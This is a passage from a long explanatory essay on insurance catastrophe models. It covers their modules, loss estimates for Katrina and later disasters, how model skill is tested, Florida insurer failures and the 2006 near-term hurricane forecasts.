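Testing the damage factors was harder. The modeler needed to know what an insurer covered on the day of the storm, including the values, ages and construction of the buildings, but insurers often had no such data. Clark also doubted that a modeler should adjust the factors to match a few storms, because chance plays a large part in the cost of any single storm. Friedman had made a similar comparison with his earthquake model. It calculated $47 million of damage to houses from the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, while engineers had estimated $114 million.

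Clark argued that if each assumption is reasonable, the output should be too, and that insurers had no good alternative. Her second point is strong, because insurers set prices and buy reinsurance every year with or without a tested estimate, and the premium-based methods of the time did not account for where the buildings stood.

The first point is less secure, because a small error at one step can become a large one at the next. In Friedman's table, the loss almost triples when the gust rises from 100 to 120 mph, so a wind calculation that is 20% too high might seem reasonable but produce an unreasonable loss estimate.

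### What later models added

Kozlowski and Mathewson divided catastrophe models into three modules, and modelers still use much the same division. The hazard module generates events and their strength at each site, the vulnerability module converts that strength into damage, and the financial module calculates what the insurer owes. Clark's model had the first two, but she described no financial module. She multiplied damage by insured value without subtracting deductibles or applying other policy terms.

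Deductibles are one reason current models treat the damage at each site as uncertain. Suppose that 1,000 houses worth $200,000 each have a deductible of $6,000, and a storm brings gusts of 120 mph. By Friedman's table, the average damage across all the houses is $5,610. That is less than the deductible, so a model that used only the average would compute no loss for the insurer. But 510 of the houses are damaged, by an average of $11,000 each. If each of them loses exactly that amount, the insurer owes $5,000 per damaged house, or $2.55 million. To compute the insurer's loss correctly, a model needs the spread of damage among similar houses as well as the average.

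The financial module also depends on the insurer's records. Kozlowski and Mathewson found that insurers often recorded the billing address instead of that of the insured building. A business with many sites could then appear in the model as one large concentration of property at its head office.

Most current models store their simulated storms as an event set, in which each storm has a yearly frequency. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Hurricane Model Output 2025* (2025) gives a formula for the average annual loss, which is the sum of each storm's loss multiplied by its yearly probability. This gives the same result as averaging losses over all the simulated years. An insurer can rerun the event set when its property changes, and can see which storms cause its worst losses.

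Clark's 1986 model covered wind only. Friedman had also computed storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, and modelers now simulate flooding from rain as well. Florida, the only US government that regulates flood catastrophe models, had released three submissions by early 2026, according to Dusseau (2026). They came from the broker Aon, the developers of a public model, and Karen Clark & Company, which Clark founded in 2007.

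Modelers now include a lot of detail in hurricane models. The newest certified version of Karen Clark & Company's model has separate vulnerability functions for manufactured homes and for structures such as sheds and detached garages, according to the company's *KCC US Hurricane Model Version 5.0 Certified by the Florida Commission*. It also covers policies that pay the extra cost of rebuilding to a newer building code.

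In 1986 Clark assumed that hurricane probabilities were stable over time, but the firm has since dropped that assumption. According to Karen Clark & Company's *KCC US Hurricane Model Version 4.0 Certified by the Florida Commission*, the previous version of its model included a shift toward more severe hurricanes, which the company's scientists had found by studying the effect of warming since 1900. This makes the model more current, but the modelers now have to estimate a trend from the same short record.

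Models also add demand surge to the losses from large disasters. In February 2025, reviewers for the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, which certifies hurricane models, examined a case in which the company had left demand surge out of one set of loss figures. Their *KCC Professional Team Report* (2025) attributes the omission to a manual error and confirms that the model was not at fault. Loss figures can therefore be wrong because someone ran a sound model incorrectly, as well as because of sampling error or wrong assumptions.

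### Event sets from machine learning

Some researchers want to replace the fitted distributions with machine learning. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, used FourCastNet, an NVIDIA neural network that forecasts global weather from patterns in past data. Each run produced ten days of weather, and Gao started the next run from the last of those days. Repeating this 1,825 times gave fifty years of continuous weather.

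An event set needs storms that could happen, whatever their dates, so it does not matter that a forecast loses its accuracy after about two weeks. The method also simulates weather for the whole world at once, so it could show how disasters in distant regions coincide, which separate regional models struggle to capture.

Simulating the fifty years took 65 hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $130. The simulation produced 2,157 cyclones over North America and the nearby oceans, or about 43 a year. That figure is hard to judge because Gao counted hurricanes together with the ordinary low-pressure storms of higher latitudes. The real number is 25 to 35 large cyclones a year, or up to 100 cyclones if weak ones are included, so how well the simulation matches depends on how strong a storm must be to count.

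Insurers could not yet use these storms. Their winds were too weak because the network's training data smooth out extremes. The grid points were about 31 kilometers apart, but local damage estimates often need a spacing of 1 to 5 kilometers. Gao did not calculate property losses or compare the storms with those in a commercial model.

Gao estimated that simulating 10,000 years would cost about $26,000 on the same processor, and that building an event set in the usual way costs at least $5 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the lower one leaves out calibration and testing. Cheap computing would mainly reduce sampling error. Gao proposes correcting the weak winds with past observations and extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that fits curves to the largest events on record. The 1-in-100-year loss would still depend, as it did in 1986, on how far a modeler extends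 a curve beyond a short record.

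## How the models performed in later disasters

Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005) explains that insurers use catastrophe models to judge future losses and, after a disaster, to estimate what it has cost them. A modeler's estimate of one hurricane's cost can be far too low without the model's probabilities being wrong, because the estimate and the probabilities depend on different parts of the model.

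*Report of the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party* (2006), by the British actuaries Fulcher, Archer-Lock and colleagues, describes how insurers estimate a hurricane's cost. About a day before landfall, the modeling firms pick the simulated storms in their event sets that most resemble the real one, and insurers look up what those storms would cost them. A few days after landfall, the firms publish a map of the storm's winds, which insurers apply to their own lists of properties. Like AIR's estimate for Andrew, these estimates do not use the yearly frequency of such storms.

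A loss estimate may be poor because the information about the storm was poor. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, in *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019), notes that early measurements are sparse and conflicting, and that surveyors cannot enter every building or see all the damage. The National Hurricane Center took six months to raise its estimate of Hurricane Michael's landfall winds from 155 to 160 mph. Modelers also reconstruct each real storm individually but generate simulated storms by a general rule, so Guy Carpenter warns that an error in a reconstruction need not appear in the simulated storms.

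Errors in the vulnerability functions or the exposure data are more serious because they distort the probabilities too. In *Using Cat Simulation Models After the Loss*, Kneuer (2005) warned insurers about using one model both to price policies and to set reserves for claims. If its damage estimates are too low, the premiums and the reserves will both be too small.

### Estimates of Katrina's cost

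Hurricane Katrina crossed southern Florida as a weak storm in August 2005, grew to Category 5 over the Gulf of Mexico and came ashore near Buras, Louisiana, on August 29. Clark's first company, now called AIR Worldwide, had two main competitors by then, Risk Management Solutions (RMS) and EQECAT. Kneuer collected all three firms' loss ranges at the end of that week. AIR Worldwide (2005) posted revisions through September. RMS raised its range twice, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Revises Hurricane Katrina Loss Estimate to $20-$35 Billion* (2005) and *New Orleans Flood Adds $15-$25B in Hurricane Katrina Insured Losses* (2005). In October, Property Claim Services (PCS) released the first estimate based on insurers' own reports, in ISO's *Preliminary Estimate Puts Insured Losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 Billion* (2005).

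| Date | Who estimated | Insured loss ($ billion) | Coverage of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 29 | RMS | 10–25 | First estimate at landfall |
| August 29 | AIR | 12–26 | First estimate at landfall |
| August 30 | AIR | 18–25 | Updated track and winds |
| By September 2 | EQECAT | 9–17 | Probably the second landfall only |
| September 2 | RMS | 20–35 | Includes oil rigs, excludes the New Orleans flood |
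| September 9 | RMS | 40–60 | Includes $15–25 billion for the flood |
| September 28 | AIR | 26.1 | Wind, storm surge and flood |
| October 4 | PCS | 34.4 | Preliminary count |

Private insurers eventually paid $41.1 billion on 1.7 million home, car and business claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010). Guy Carpenter's *Hurricane Katrina* (2025) gives a larger figure of $104 billion in 2024 prices. Inflation alone would raise $41.1 billion to only about $66 billion. The $16.1 billion that the federal flood insurance program paid would explain most of the difference if the larger figure includes it.

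The top of EQECAT's range was 41% of what private insurers paid, the top of AIR's was 63%, and the top of RMS's September 2 range was 85%. But Kneuer warned at the time that all three ranges were low, because they covered mainly wind and probably left out insured flood damage, most marine losses and the cost of settling claims. Kneuer guessed that onshore wind damage was about $22 billion, close to the wind portion of AIR's final estimate. An insurer that treated the early ranges as forecasts of its total bill misread them, although the firms had published them as estimates of insured losses.

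RMS's September 9 range contained the final figure, near its lower end. The midpoint of $50 billion was 22% too high. RMS may have counted some flood claims that the federal program later paid. If federal payments belong in the comparison, the total is $57.2 billion, near the top of the range.

AIR's final estimate was 36% too low, even though its engineers had surveyed the damage and its staff had mapped the flood from aerial photographs. *Through the Eye of the Storm*, by Verisk, which now runs AIR's business, says the flood work came within 5% of PCS's eventual figure. AIR's total is that close only after adding 30% for demand surge, which raises it to $34.0 billion, and only when compared with PCS's preliminary count. Even with the addition, it was 17% below what insurers finally paid.

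### Where the extra losses came from

AIR's figures allow a rough division of the loss between wind and water. AIR Worldwide (2005) estimated water damage at $22.6 billion from the New Orleans flood and $21.4 billion from storm surge elsewhere. Lalonde (2006) explains in *Why Don't Catastrophe Models Work?* that AIR assumed private insurers would pay for 10% of this water damage. The wind figure below is AIR's $26.1 billion minus that 10%.

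| Part of the loss | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Wind | 21.7 |
| New Orleans flood (10% of the damage) | 2.3 |
| Storm surge elsewhere (10% of the damage) | 2.1 |
| Demand surge (30% of the above) | 7.9 |
| Remainder, including undervalued commercial property | 7.1 |
| Paid by private insurers | 41.1 |

This division depends heavily on the assumption that private insurers paid for 10% of the water damage. If they paid for 22%, nothing is left for commercial property to explain. The right percentage depended on policy wording and the courts as well as on engineering. Standard policies excluded flood, but Mississippi's attorney general sued to make insurers cover it, and it was hard to tell wind damage from water damage in a house that had suffered both.

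AIR's model simulated storm surge but not inland flooding, because most insurners did not cover floods. *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025) recounts that modelers had also expected the levees to hold better than they did. Power cuts and the evacuation of staff then stopped the pumps, so the water stayed. *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats* (Ellingson, 2007) lists earlier storm surge floods in New Orleans in 1915, 1947 and 1965. The flood of 2005 was the same kind of disaster, though it was up to five feet deeper than that of 1965 and reached seven times as many houses. Artemis reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re counts the levee failures among the "black swan" causes of loss that nobody anticipated, which is too generous to the modelers given the earlier floods.

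Katrina's surge was far higher than its winds suggested. Meteorologists now classify it as a Category 3 hurricane at landfall, which the Saffir-Simpson scale then paired with a surge of 9 to 12 feet, but parts of the Mississippi coast had more than 25 feet. Katrina was very large, and the water it had piled up as a Category 5 storm kept moving after the winds weakened. Muir-Wood writes in *The lessons from "last year's" catastrophes* that the standard surge model could not reproduce this, and that RMS needed a more detailed simulation of the ocean and atmosphere. The error also affected the probabilities, because any simulated storm that weakened before landfall would have had too little surge.

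Demand surge is the largest addition in the table, and Verisk's staff concede that the factors they used were too small. Ellingson separates the rise in labor and material prices from three other effects that insurers often include in demand surge. Damage gets worse before it can be repaired. For example, rain came in through torn air-conditioning ducts, and evacuated houses then stood wet for two weeks in the summer heat. Overworked insurers also check claims less carefully, and political pressure leads them to pay for things their policies exclude. All three effects grow with the size of the disaster, so a modeler who calibrates on moderate storms will underestimate them in a large one.

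Insurers' own data on commercial buildings contained errors. When AIR checked its clients' records, nine out of ten commercial properties had a recorded replacement value below an engineering estimate. If a $10 million building is recorded at $6 million and a storm destroys 30% of it, the model calculates a loss of $1.8 million, but the owner claims $3 million. More than half the companies lacked the building's construction type or use for over a third of their policies, and some had miscoded the floating casinos at Biloxi, Mississippi. Businesses with little physical damage also claimed for lost income. AIR's staff telephoned hotels and found that many had closed because the whole region had shut down.

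Better software would not correct the building values. Karen Clark told Naik in 2025 that commercial data are still strikingly poor because raising the recorded values would raise the modeled losses and probably the premiums.

It remains unclear whether the models had given Katrina a sensible probability. Lalonde showed that AIR's event set already included losses as large as Katrina's and larger, and Clark argued in Carrier Management that the models should have accounted for a loss of that size. She blamed insurers for relying too heavily on their probable maximum loss. For many insurers, that figure came mostly from one region, so they overlooked concentrations of property elsewhere. But an event set that included losses of $40 billion nationwide could still understate the risk in New Orleans, because it had no inland flooding there. An insurer with much of its business in the city needed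 accurate local probabilities.

### Surprises in other disasters

When three windstorms struck Europe in December 1999, the modeling firms estimated the industry's total losses quickly and accurately, according to Fulcher and colleagues, but individual insurers' losses were harder to estimate. Errors at different companies partly cancel in a total, so a model can be accurate for the industry and still misjudge a particular insurer. After the four Florida hurricanes of 2004, a Swiss Re executive told Insurance Journal that local insurers' estimates had often been too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

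In earthquakes, buildings and ground have behaved in ways the models did not include. Fulcher and colleagues describe the modeled estimates for the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California as inaccurate, and put demand surge after Northridge and Andrew at 20% to 40%. Modelers then recalibrated their earthquake models to losses without demand surge, which they added as a separate adjustment. Muir-Wood writes that Northridge also exposed flaws in steel-framed buildings that engineers had thought earthquake-proof, and that homeowners claimed more than expected.

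In 2011 a modest earthquake struck directly beneath Christchurch, New Zealand, and the shaking made wet soil behave like a liquid. Damage from this liquefaction can cost more than damage from the shaking, and modelers had to start treating it separately. In Japan that year, the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake sent a tsunami ashore. Guy Carpenter attributes both surprises to models that did not extrapolate far enough beyond past events. Muir-Wood admits that modelers had not fully absorbed the warning from the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

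The losses from the floods in Thailand later in 2011 had a different cause. In the 1990s developers had put huge industrial parks on cheap land in the main river's flood plain. A month of flooding ruined the factories and interrupted supplies to companies around the world. Better modeling of the flooding alone would not have revealed the danger to an insurer that did not know how much of its business depended on those factories. RMS responded by searching for similar concentrations in other countries.

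Mallon writes in *Making effective models* that Hurricane Ike looked fairly minor at first in 2008, but insurers' losses rose far above the modeled figures. Muir-Wood blames lawsuits, inflated claims, and poor construction in a state that had escaped recent hurricanes. Waves rather than wind did most of the damage to offshore platforms. When Sandy flooded New York in 2012, hospitals and businesses had their most expensive equipment in the basement, a detail modelers had not tracked.

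Modelers' first loss estimates for Hurricane Ian, which struck southwestern Florida in September 2022, ranged from $28 billion to $74 billion. *The Florida property insurance market ran aground. Can the ship be righted?*, by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, reports this range and attributes most of the spread to uncertainty about lawsuits. By June 2023 insurers had reported only $16.7 billion of losses in Florida, but the claims were still growing, and Milliman thought that their pace supported the higher estimates.

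Hurricane Helene caused severe flooding and landslides far from the coast in 2024, including around Asheville in the mountains of North Carolina. The insurance broker Jencap, quoted by Naik, said that traditional models had focused on the coast and underestimated the inland flooding. Many homeowners around Asheville had no flood insurance because they lived outside the official flood zones. Clark describes a circular problem in which insurers won't offer cover that they have no good model to price. The gap in the models therefore hurt homeowners more directly than insurers, and comparing modeled with insured losses would miss most of the damage.

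### Are the estimates usually too low?

Guy Carpenter found more underestimates than overestimates, both worldwide and in AIR's and RMS's estimates for American hurricanes. JLT Re, another reinsurance broker, studied about 15 hurricanes since 2004, and Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope* summarizes its results. The models did fairly well on windstorms with moderate losses, wherever they came ashore, but badly on Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where causes that the models left out accounted for a large part of the losses, possibly most. The ranges of the loss estimates did not reliably narrow as more information arrived.

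Both surveys include the same firms' estimates for American hurricanes, so they are not fully independent confirmations. Selecting the costliest storms also tends to pick out those in which something unexpected went wrong, and estimates for these would look too low even if the modelers had no bias across all storms. Guy Carpenter's explanation is that early surveys miss hidden damage. This would cause a real bias in estimates made after an event, but would not by itself make the model's probabilities too low.

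The hurricanes of 2017 (Harvey, Irma and Maria) were the exception in JLT Re's 2018 study, which found that the models had not generally underestimated their losses. But a co-author told Lerner, in *USA: Gaps in catastrophe risk modeling point to path forward*, that it remained to be seen how 2017 would turn out. Florida insurers then kept raising their estimates of Irma's cost. At four companies whose records Milliman examined, the estimate at least doubled between June 2018 and 2022, and at one of them it nearly quadrupled. Some model estimates that looked too high in 2018 may therefore have been about right, or too low.

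### Scoring models against past hurricanes

A model that makes many errors may still be worth using if the alternative is worse. *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, a 1999 paper by Pielke, Landsea and colleagues, proposed a benchmark. It began with a weather forecaster in the 1880s who predicted each day whether there would be a tornado and was right 96.6% of the time. The forecaster would have been right 98.2% of the time by predicting "no tornado" every day. Meteorologists say a forecast has skill only if it beats a simple rule like this.

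One suggestion for hurricanes was to use past losses adjusted to present conditions, a procedure called normalization. The basic formula multiplies the original damage by the ratio of present to past values for three quantities: the price level, real wealth per person, and the population of the coastal counties that the storm struck. The New England hurricane of 1938 did $306 million of damage. By 1995 prices had risen 11.75-fold and real wealth per person 2.224-fold, while the population of the 11 coastal counties had grown 2.08-fold, from 2.336 million to 4.860 million.

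$306 million × 11.75 × 2.224 × 2.08 = about $16.6 billion

A repeat in 1995 would therefore have done about $16.6 billion of damage, insured and uninsured. Adjusting for inflation alone gives only $3.6 billion. By the same method, the hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 would have caused more than $80 billion of damage in 1998, almost three times as much as Andrew. Insurers covered about half of total losses in recent storms, so they could have seen from this calculation, without any simulation, that a $7 billion ceiling on hurricane losses was far too low.

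Pielke and colleagues score a model by comparing its error with the benchmark's. Suppose the benchmark, an estimate based on normalized losses from past storms, is $100 million for a hurricane that actually costs an insurer $150 million. A model that predicted $175 million has skill, because its error was $25 million and the benchmark's was $50 million. A model that predicted $200 million has no skill, because its error was the same as the benchmark's, and one that predicted $50 million did worse than the benchmark.

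They also compared the normalized losses with AIR's estimates of what past hurricanes would have cost insurers in 1998. AIR's estimates came to 56% of the normalized total for storms from 1952 to 1995. If insurers covered 50% of losses, AIR's figures were about 12% too high overall, which is close for such rough methods. But a total over 44 years can hide large errors in single storms. Both calculations also started from the same list of real hurricanes, so the agreement supports AIR's damage estimates but is no evidence that its simulated storms occurred with the right frequency.

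Normalization uses population as a crude measure of the buildings in a storm's path and takes no account of stronger building codes. Pielke and colleagues added a correction for housing growing faster than population and called for further refinement. Their benchmark still has an advantage over the checks that Moody's, the credit rating agency, described in 1997, because all the models could pass those checks and share the same error. Moody's analysts checked the models' input data, varied their assumptions, compared them with one another and read the modelers' résumés.

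### Why a 1-in-100-year loss is nearly impossible to test

Suppose a model puts an insurer's 1-in-100-year loss at $500 million, and no annual loss exceeds that amount for thirty years. If the model is right and the years are independent, the chance of this is 0.99^30, or 74%. If the true return period is 50 years, so that the annual risk is twice the model's estimate, the chance is 0.98^30, or 55%. The thirty-year record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the model is right. Someone who initially thought the two return periods equally likely would end up 58% confident that the model was right.

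To rule out the 50-year figure at the usual 5% level, the insurer would need about 150 years without a larger loss. Checking for too many large losses is also a weak test. Two or more losses above $500 million in thirty years would be good grounds for rejecting the model, since they would have less than a 4% chance of occurring if the model were correct. But if the true return period is 50 years, this test would detect the error only 12% of the time. With a thousand years of losses, a similar test would detect it about 85% of the time.

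No insurer has such a record, and the property, the businesses and the climate would all change long before it was complete. WTW's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of model land* (2024) makes this point about rare losses in general. Modelers also revise their products after each bad season, as they did after 2005, when they began issuing five-year hurricane forecasts, so the next decade of losses tests a different model.

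Combining results from many insurers or regions could provide more data. Pielke and colleagues proposed a shared archive of losses and predictions for this purpose, since one storm produces a separate result for each insurer. But these results are not independent. If a hurricane strikes Miami, fifty companies that insure houses there will all have large losses, and their combined results will provide little more information about hurricane frequency than one company's would. The combined results would be much more useful for testing the vulnerability functions, because the companies insure different houses. Regions with unrelated hazards could provide more independent evidence about frequency, if the same model covers them all.

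Modelers can directly test their estimates of more common losses. Fulcher and colleagues note that five to ten years is enough to check an ordinary estimate of average claims. Kneuer thought hurricane and earthquake models were most dependable for return periods of about 25 to 75 years, and that beyond 250 years modelers had to extrapolate from smaller events. Guy Carpenter also checks individual parts of a model, for example by comparing its wind speeds for Heathrow airport with the range that published research supports.

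When a supposedly rare loss occurs early, an insurer has to decide whether the model was wrong or the year was unlucky. WTW notes that those who trusted the model beforehand will usually blame luck. Under Bayes' rule, the answer depends heavily on that initial trust. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that a loss is a 1-in-200-year event, as modeled, and a 10% chance that it is really a 1-in-20-year event. If the loss occurs in the first year, the insurer's confidence in the model should fall to 47%. If it had started at 99%, it should fall only to 91%.

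Lalonde reported that AIR's model gave three or more hurricane landfalls in Florida in one year a return period of 40 years, and four or more a return period of 204 years. State officials counted four in 2004, while AIR counted three because Ivan's center came ashore in Alabama. The state counted another four in 2005. Even at the lower threshold of three, the model implies a 1 in 1,600 chance of two such years in a row if the years are independent. That figure overstates the evidence against the model, because people noticed the pair only after it had happened. But Muir-Wood says that 2004 did persuade RMS to simulate hurricanes that partly cluster, which makes very active seasons more likely.

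### Did the models prevent insolvencies?

Insurers can judge the models by the consequences of using them, even if they cannot verify the probabilities. Milliman's *Taking catastrophe models out of the black box* (2022) makes the strongest claim for the models. It says that Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers while Katrina, a far costlier storm, bankrupted none, and it credits the better pricing and reinsurance that models made possible. But a work it cites, by Churney and Ma, reports that three insurers failed after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005.

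The best documented of these failures is Southern Family, part of the Poe group in Tampa. According to the Florida Department of Financial Services' *Insolvency Report* (2016), it had a surplus of $93.1 million in June 2004. After that summer's hurricanes it reported $18.8 million, and by March 2006 it was $14.8 million short of covering its liabilities. Katrina was one of the eight storms that ruined it, but Wilma was the costliest of the 2005 storms. When a court ordered its liquidation in June 2006, Southern Family still had about 44,500 policies, more than twice as many as any 1992 failure whose policy count is known. Churney and Ma describe the failed companies as very small, which does not fit Southern Family well.

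Southern Family had plenty of reinsurance. From July 2005 its reinsurers took 78% of its home insurance business, and it had bought the most cover the state's hurricane fund offered. But it had underestimated its 2004 claims. During 2005 it added $23.4 million to its estimate of earlier claims, more than the entire surplus it had reported at the end of 2004. State investigators also found that it had wrongly recorded premium payments as capital. It may therefore have been insolvent months before Katrina formed.

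PropertyCasualty360's *For Poe, Florida's Balmy Breezes Blew Too Hard Too Often* (2006) reports that American Superior also failed after the 2004 storms, and describes Poe as the second major insurer to fail because of the eight hurricanes of 2004 and 2005. Milliman's claim may be true of Katrina's losses alone, since 97% of them arose in Louisiana and Mississippi, but it is misleading as evidence for the models because it leaves out the other hurricanes of those two years.

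Insurers as a group survived much larger losses than in 1992. Guy Carpenter put the cost of seven hurricanes in 2004 and 2005 at $78 billion, about five times Andrew's, and fewer companies failed. Some survivors still lost heavily. Euromoney's *Confusion amid devastation* reported that Montpelier Re, a Bermuda reinsurer, expected Katrina to cost it between 30% and 45% of its $1.5 billion of capital. Models probably helped, but so did the reinsurance available from Florida's hurricane fund and the new Bermuda companies, and the failure counts don't show how much each contributed.

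The next wave of failures is harder to reconcile with the idea that models keep insurers solvent. Ten Florida insurers with 16.4% of the state's property insurance market failed between Irma in 2017 and February 2023, nine of them in 2021 or later. Demotech, the main rating agency for Florida's insurers, required them to have reinsurance for a 1-in-130-year hurricane and for two separate 1-in-100-year hurricanes. By one estimate, Irma was only a 1-in-15 to 1-in-20-year event. Insurance Journal's *Head Scratcher?* (2023) gives the state's reasons for four of the failures.

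| Insurer | Liquidated | Market share at the time of Irma | Reasons in the state's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Fidelity | June 2022 | 0.9% | Hurricane Ida losses beyond its reinsurance; no reinsurance for the 2022 season; earlier lawsuits |
| Weston | August 2022 | 0.6% | Too few assets or too little reinsurance for the hurricane season |
| Federated National | September 2022 | 5.0% | Poor results, shrinking surplus, endangered rating |
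| United | February 2023 | 3.3% | Years of losses, many lawsuits, reserves for Hurricane Ian $140 million too low |

Milliman, like most of the industry, blames lawsuits, which Florida law made cheap and profitable to bring. The state had 76% of the country's property insurance litigation in 2021 but only 7% of the claims. Policyholders' representatives blame management, saying some owners moved profits into affiliated companies and left the insurers short of reserves. The state's general list of causes includes improper dealings with affiliates and does not mention litigation, though an official told Insurance Journal that litigation was behind several of the listed items. Both explanations could be true, since an insurer with a small surplus is less able to absorb growing claims.

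Growing claims can also make an insurer's loss from an ordinary hurricane as large as the loss expected from a rare one. In Clark's 1986 figures, the 1-in-100-year loss was 2.6 times the 1-in-20-year loss. At that ratio, a 1-in-20-year hurricane would cost the insurer more than the 1-in-100-year loss if its claims quadrupled, as they nearly did for one of Milliman's four companies. The insurer would then have bought too little reinsurance even if the model had estimated the winds, damage and frequency correctly.

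Demotech's standard could also lead many insurers to fail at once. Milliman warned that a single hurricane that exceeded the standard could ruin much of the market, because most Florida insurers had little surplus beyond their reinsurance. A milder storm could have the same effect if the models underestimated its losses, since companies that bought cover up to the same modeled return period would run out of it together.

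## The five-year hurricane forecasts of 2006

A catastrophe model needs a yearly frequency of hurricane landfalls, and modelers had always taken it from the long-run record, usually since 1900. In 2006, after two seasons in which hurricanes cost insurers about $80 billion, AIR, EQECAT and RMS each introduced a near-term model, which used a forecast of the frequency for about the next five years. AIR presented its version as an experiment. RMS recommended that insurers, reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators use its forecast for all standard purposes.

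### The case for a busier Atlantic

A long-run average predicts the next few years of hurricane activity well only if that activity has no trend and is not in an unusually busy or quiet phase. Writing for RMS in *Atlantic basin, U.S. and Caribbean landfall activity rates over the 2006–2010 period*, Lonfat, Boissonnade and Muir-Wood (2007) argued that the Atlantic had been in a busy phase since 1995. It averaged 8.5 hurricanes a year from 1995 to 2005, compared with 6.2 since 1950. Major hurricanes, those with winds of at least 111 mph, had risen from 2.7 to 4.1 a year. Scientists disagreed about whether the cause was a natural cycle in sea temperature, global warming or cleaner air, but most expected the high activity to last another ten years or more.

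RMS chose five years partly because insurers rarely plan further ahead. Five years is also close to the average length of the El Niño cycle, a warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to suppress Atlantic hurricanes, so its effects partly even out over that period. Forecasts for a single season were too volatile for setting prices, since they could change by more than 100% from one year to the next.

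The evidence was weaker for landfalls, which cause nearly all the insured damage. From 1995 to 2003, only about 10% of the Atlantic's major hurricanes struck the United States as major hurricanes, compared with an average of 27% since 1950. Landfalls became frequent only in 2004 and 2005. Pielke (2009), in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, found no trend in landfalls or in normalized damage since 1900, and noted that the extra Atlantic storms had mostly formed far to the east. He also calculated that someone who knew the number of Atlantic storms in each season from 2000 to 2008, and assumed that the usual share would strike the United States as hurricanes, would have predicted landfalls better than the long-run average in only five of the nine years.

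RMS's scientists replied that landfalls are so few that a change in their frequency could be undetectable. They also found that years with at least seven Atlantic hurricanes averaged 2.2 American landfalls, compared with 1.2 in quieter years. But the link between busy seasons and landfalls is too weak to make a forecast for any particular five years reliable.

### Four scientists in Bermuda

RMS tried to settle the matter by expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgments into probabilities. Engineers often use it to assess earthquake risk, but it was rare in meteorology. In October 2005, about six weeks after Katrina, the company brought four scientists together at a hotel in Bermuda. Jim Elsner of Florida State University studied hurricane statistics, and Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied hurricanes and climate. Tom Knutson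 built climate models at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and Mark Saunders of University College London made seasonal forecasts.

Before the meeting, RMS sent the participants the official record of Atlantic storms, with averages for various periods, and an outline of how its model classified hurricanes. RMS did not tell them how a change in frequency would affect insured losses. An RMS mediator asked them how many hurricanes would form each year from 2006 to 2010, how many would strike the United States, how many would strike the Caribbean, and how long the high activity would last.

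For the whole Atlantic, the scientists gave 90% of the weight to the years since 1995 and 10% to the record since 1950. This produced a forecast of 8.2 hurricanes a year, 3.9 of them major. For American landfalls, each scientist gave the probability that the yearly rate would exceed certain benchmarks, such as the average since 1900. RMS converted these answers into rates, assuming that yearly landfalls follow a Poisson distribution, and averaged them across the panel. This gave about 2.1 landfalls a year, including 0.9 by major hurricanes, compared with long-run averages of 1.7 and about 0.66.

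RMS checked the second figure by multiplying the panel's forecast of 3.9 major Atlantic hurricanes a year by 27%, the share that usually reaches the United States, which gives about one a year. This was a weak check because both figures came from the same panel. RMS also expected the share to be anywhere from 20% to 30%, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 a year.

The participants later gave different accounts of the meeting. Lonfat and colleagues call it a formal elicitation, but Elsner told the Sarasota Herald-Tribune that "we were just winging it". *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports that Elsner had expected a scholarly discussion and grew uneasy when he realized RMS wanted numbers for its software. Emanuel later doubted that anyone could make a credible five-year forecast of major hurricanes, while Knutson said he would give the same answers again. The accounts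 also conflict on how closely the scientists agreed. St. John writes that their estimates had little in common except being above average, whereas RMS reported differences of about 10% for all landfalls and under 5% for major ones.

Elsner also wanted to discuss where the storms would strike, because his research suggested they would shift north toward the Carolinas. He says the facilitator told him there was no time. Lonfat and colleagues confirm that the panel did not settle the question and that RMS's staff answered it afterward. The staff put the largest increases on Florida's east coast and in Georgia and the Carolinas.

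### How 2.1 landfalls became 40% higher losses

The panel's total was 24% above the long-run rate, but RMS raised the rate of major hurricanes by 35% and that of weaker ones by 20%. According to Pielke, major hurricanes have caused about 85% of the damage. Weighting the two increases by share of damage raises average losses by about 33%. The rest of the 40% increase in losses probably came from where RMS placed the extra storms, since Florida's east coast has some of the most expensive property in their path.

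Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006) gives RMS's published increases in projected hurricane losses as 40% for the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and 25% to 30% farther north. In a 2009 review for the Society of Actuaries, Clark explained that the extra major hurricanes raised these figures to nearly 50% in the south and 40% for the whole country.

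The increase was smaller for rare losses, at 15% to 25% for return periods of 50 to 100 years. If damaging storms become 35% more frequent, the old 1-in-135-year loss becomes the new 1-in-100-year loss. Based on how losses grew with the return period in Clark's 1986 figures, this would raise the 1-in-100-year loss by about 20%, while the average annual loss would rise by the full 35%.

### AIR's forecast from sea temperature

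AIR used sea temperature instead of a panel. Its scientists forecast the temperature of the Atlantic for the next five years, then estimated from past data how warm water affects hurricane risk in each region. The resulting event set had average losses 40% higher than the standard model's, but AIR was much more cautious about using it. In AIR Worldwide's *White Paper Cautions Against Over-reliance on Near-term View of Hurricane Risk* (2006), Clark, then the company's chief executive, called the standard model "still the most credible" and advised insurers to use the new one only to test how sensitive their results were.

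In 2007 AIR stopped forecasting the sea temperature. It based the revised event set on the years since 1900 in which the Atlantic had been warm, about half of them, and the increase in losses fell to 16%. The new figure measured only how much higher hurricane losses are when the ocean is warm. An insurer that used it as a forecast had to assume that the ocean would stay warm.

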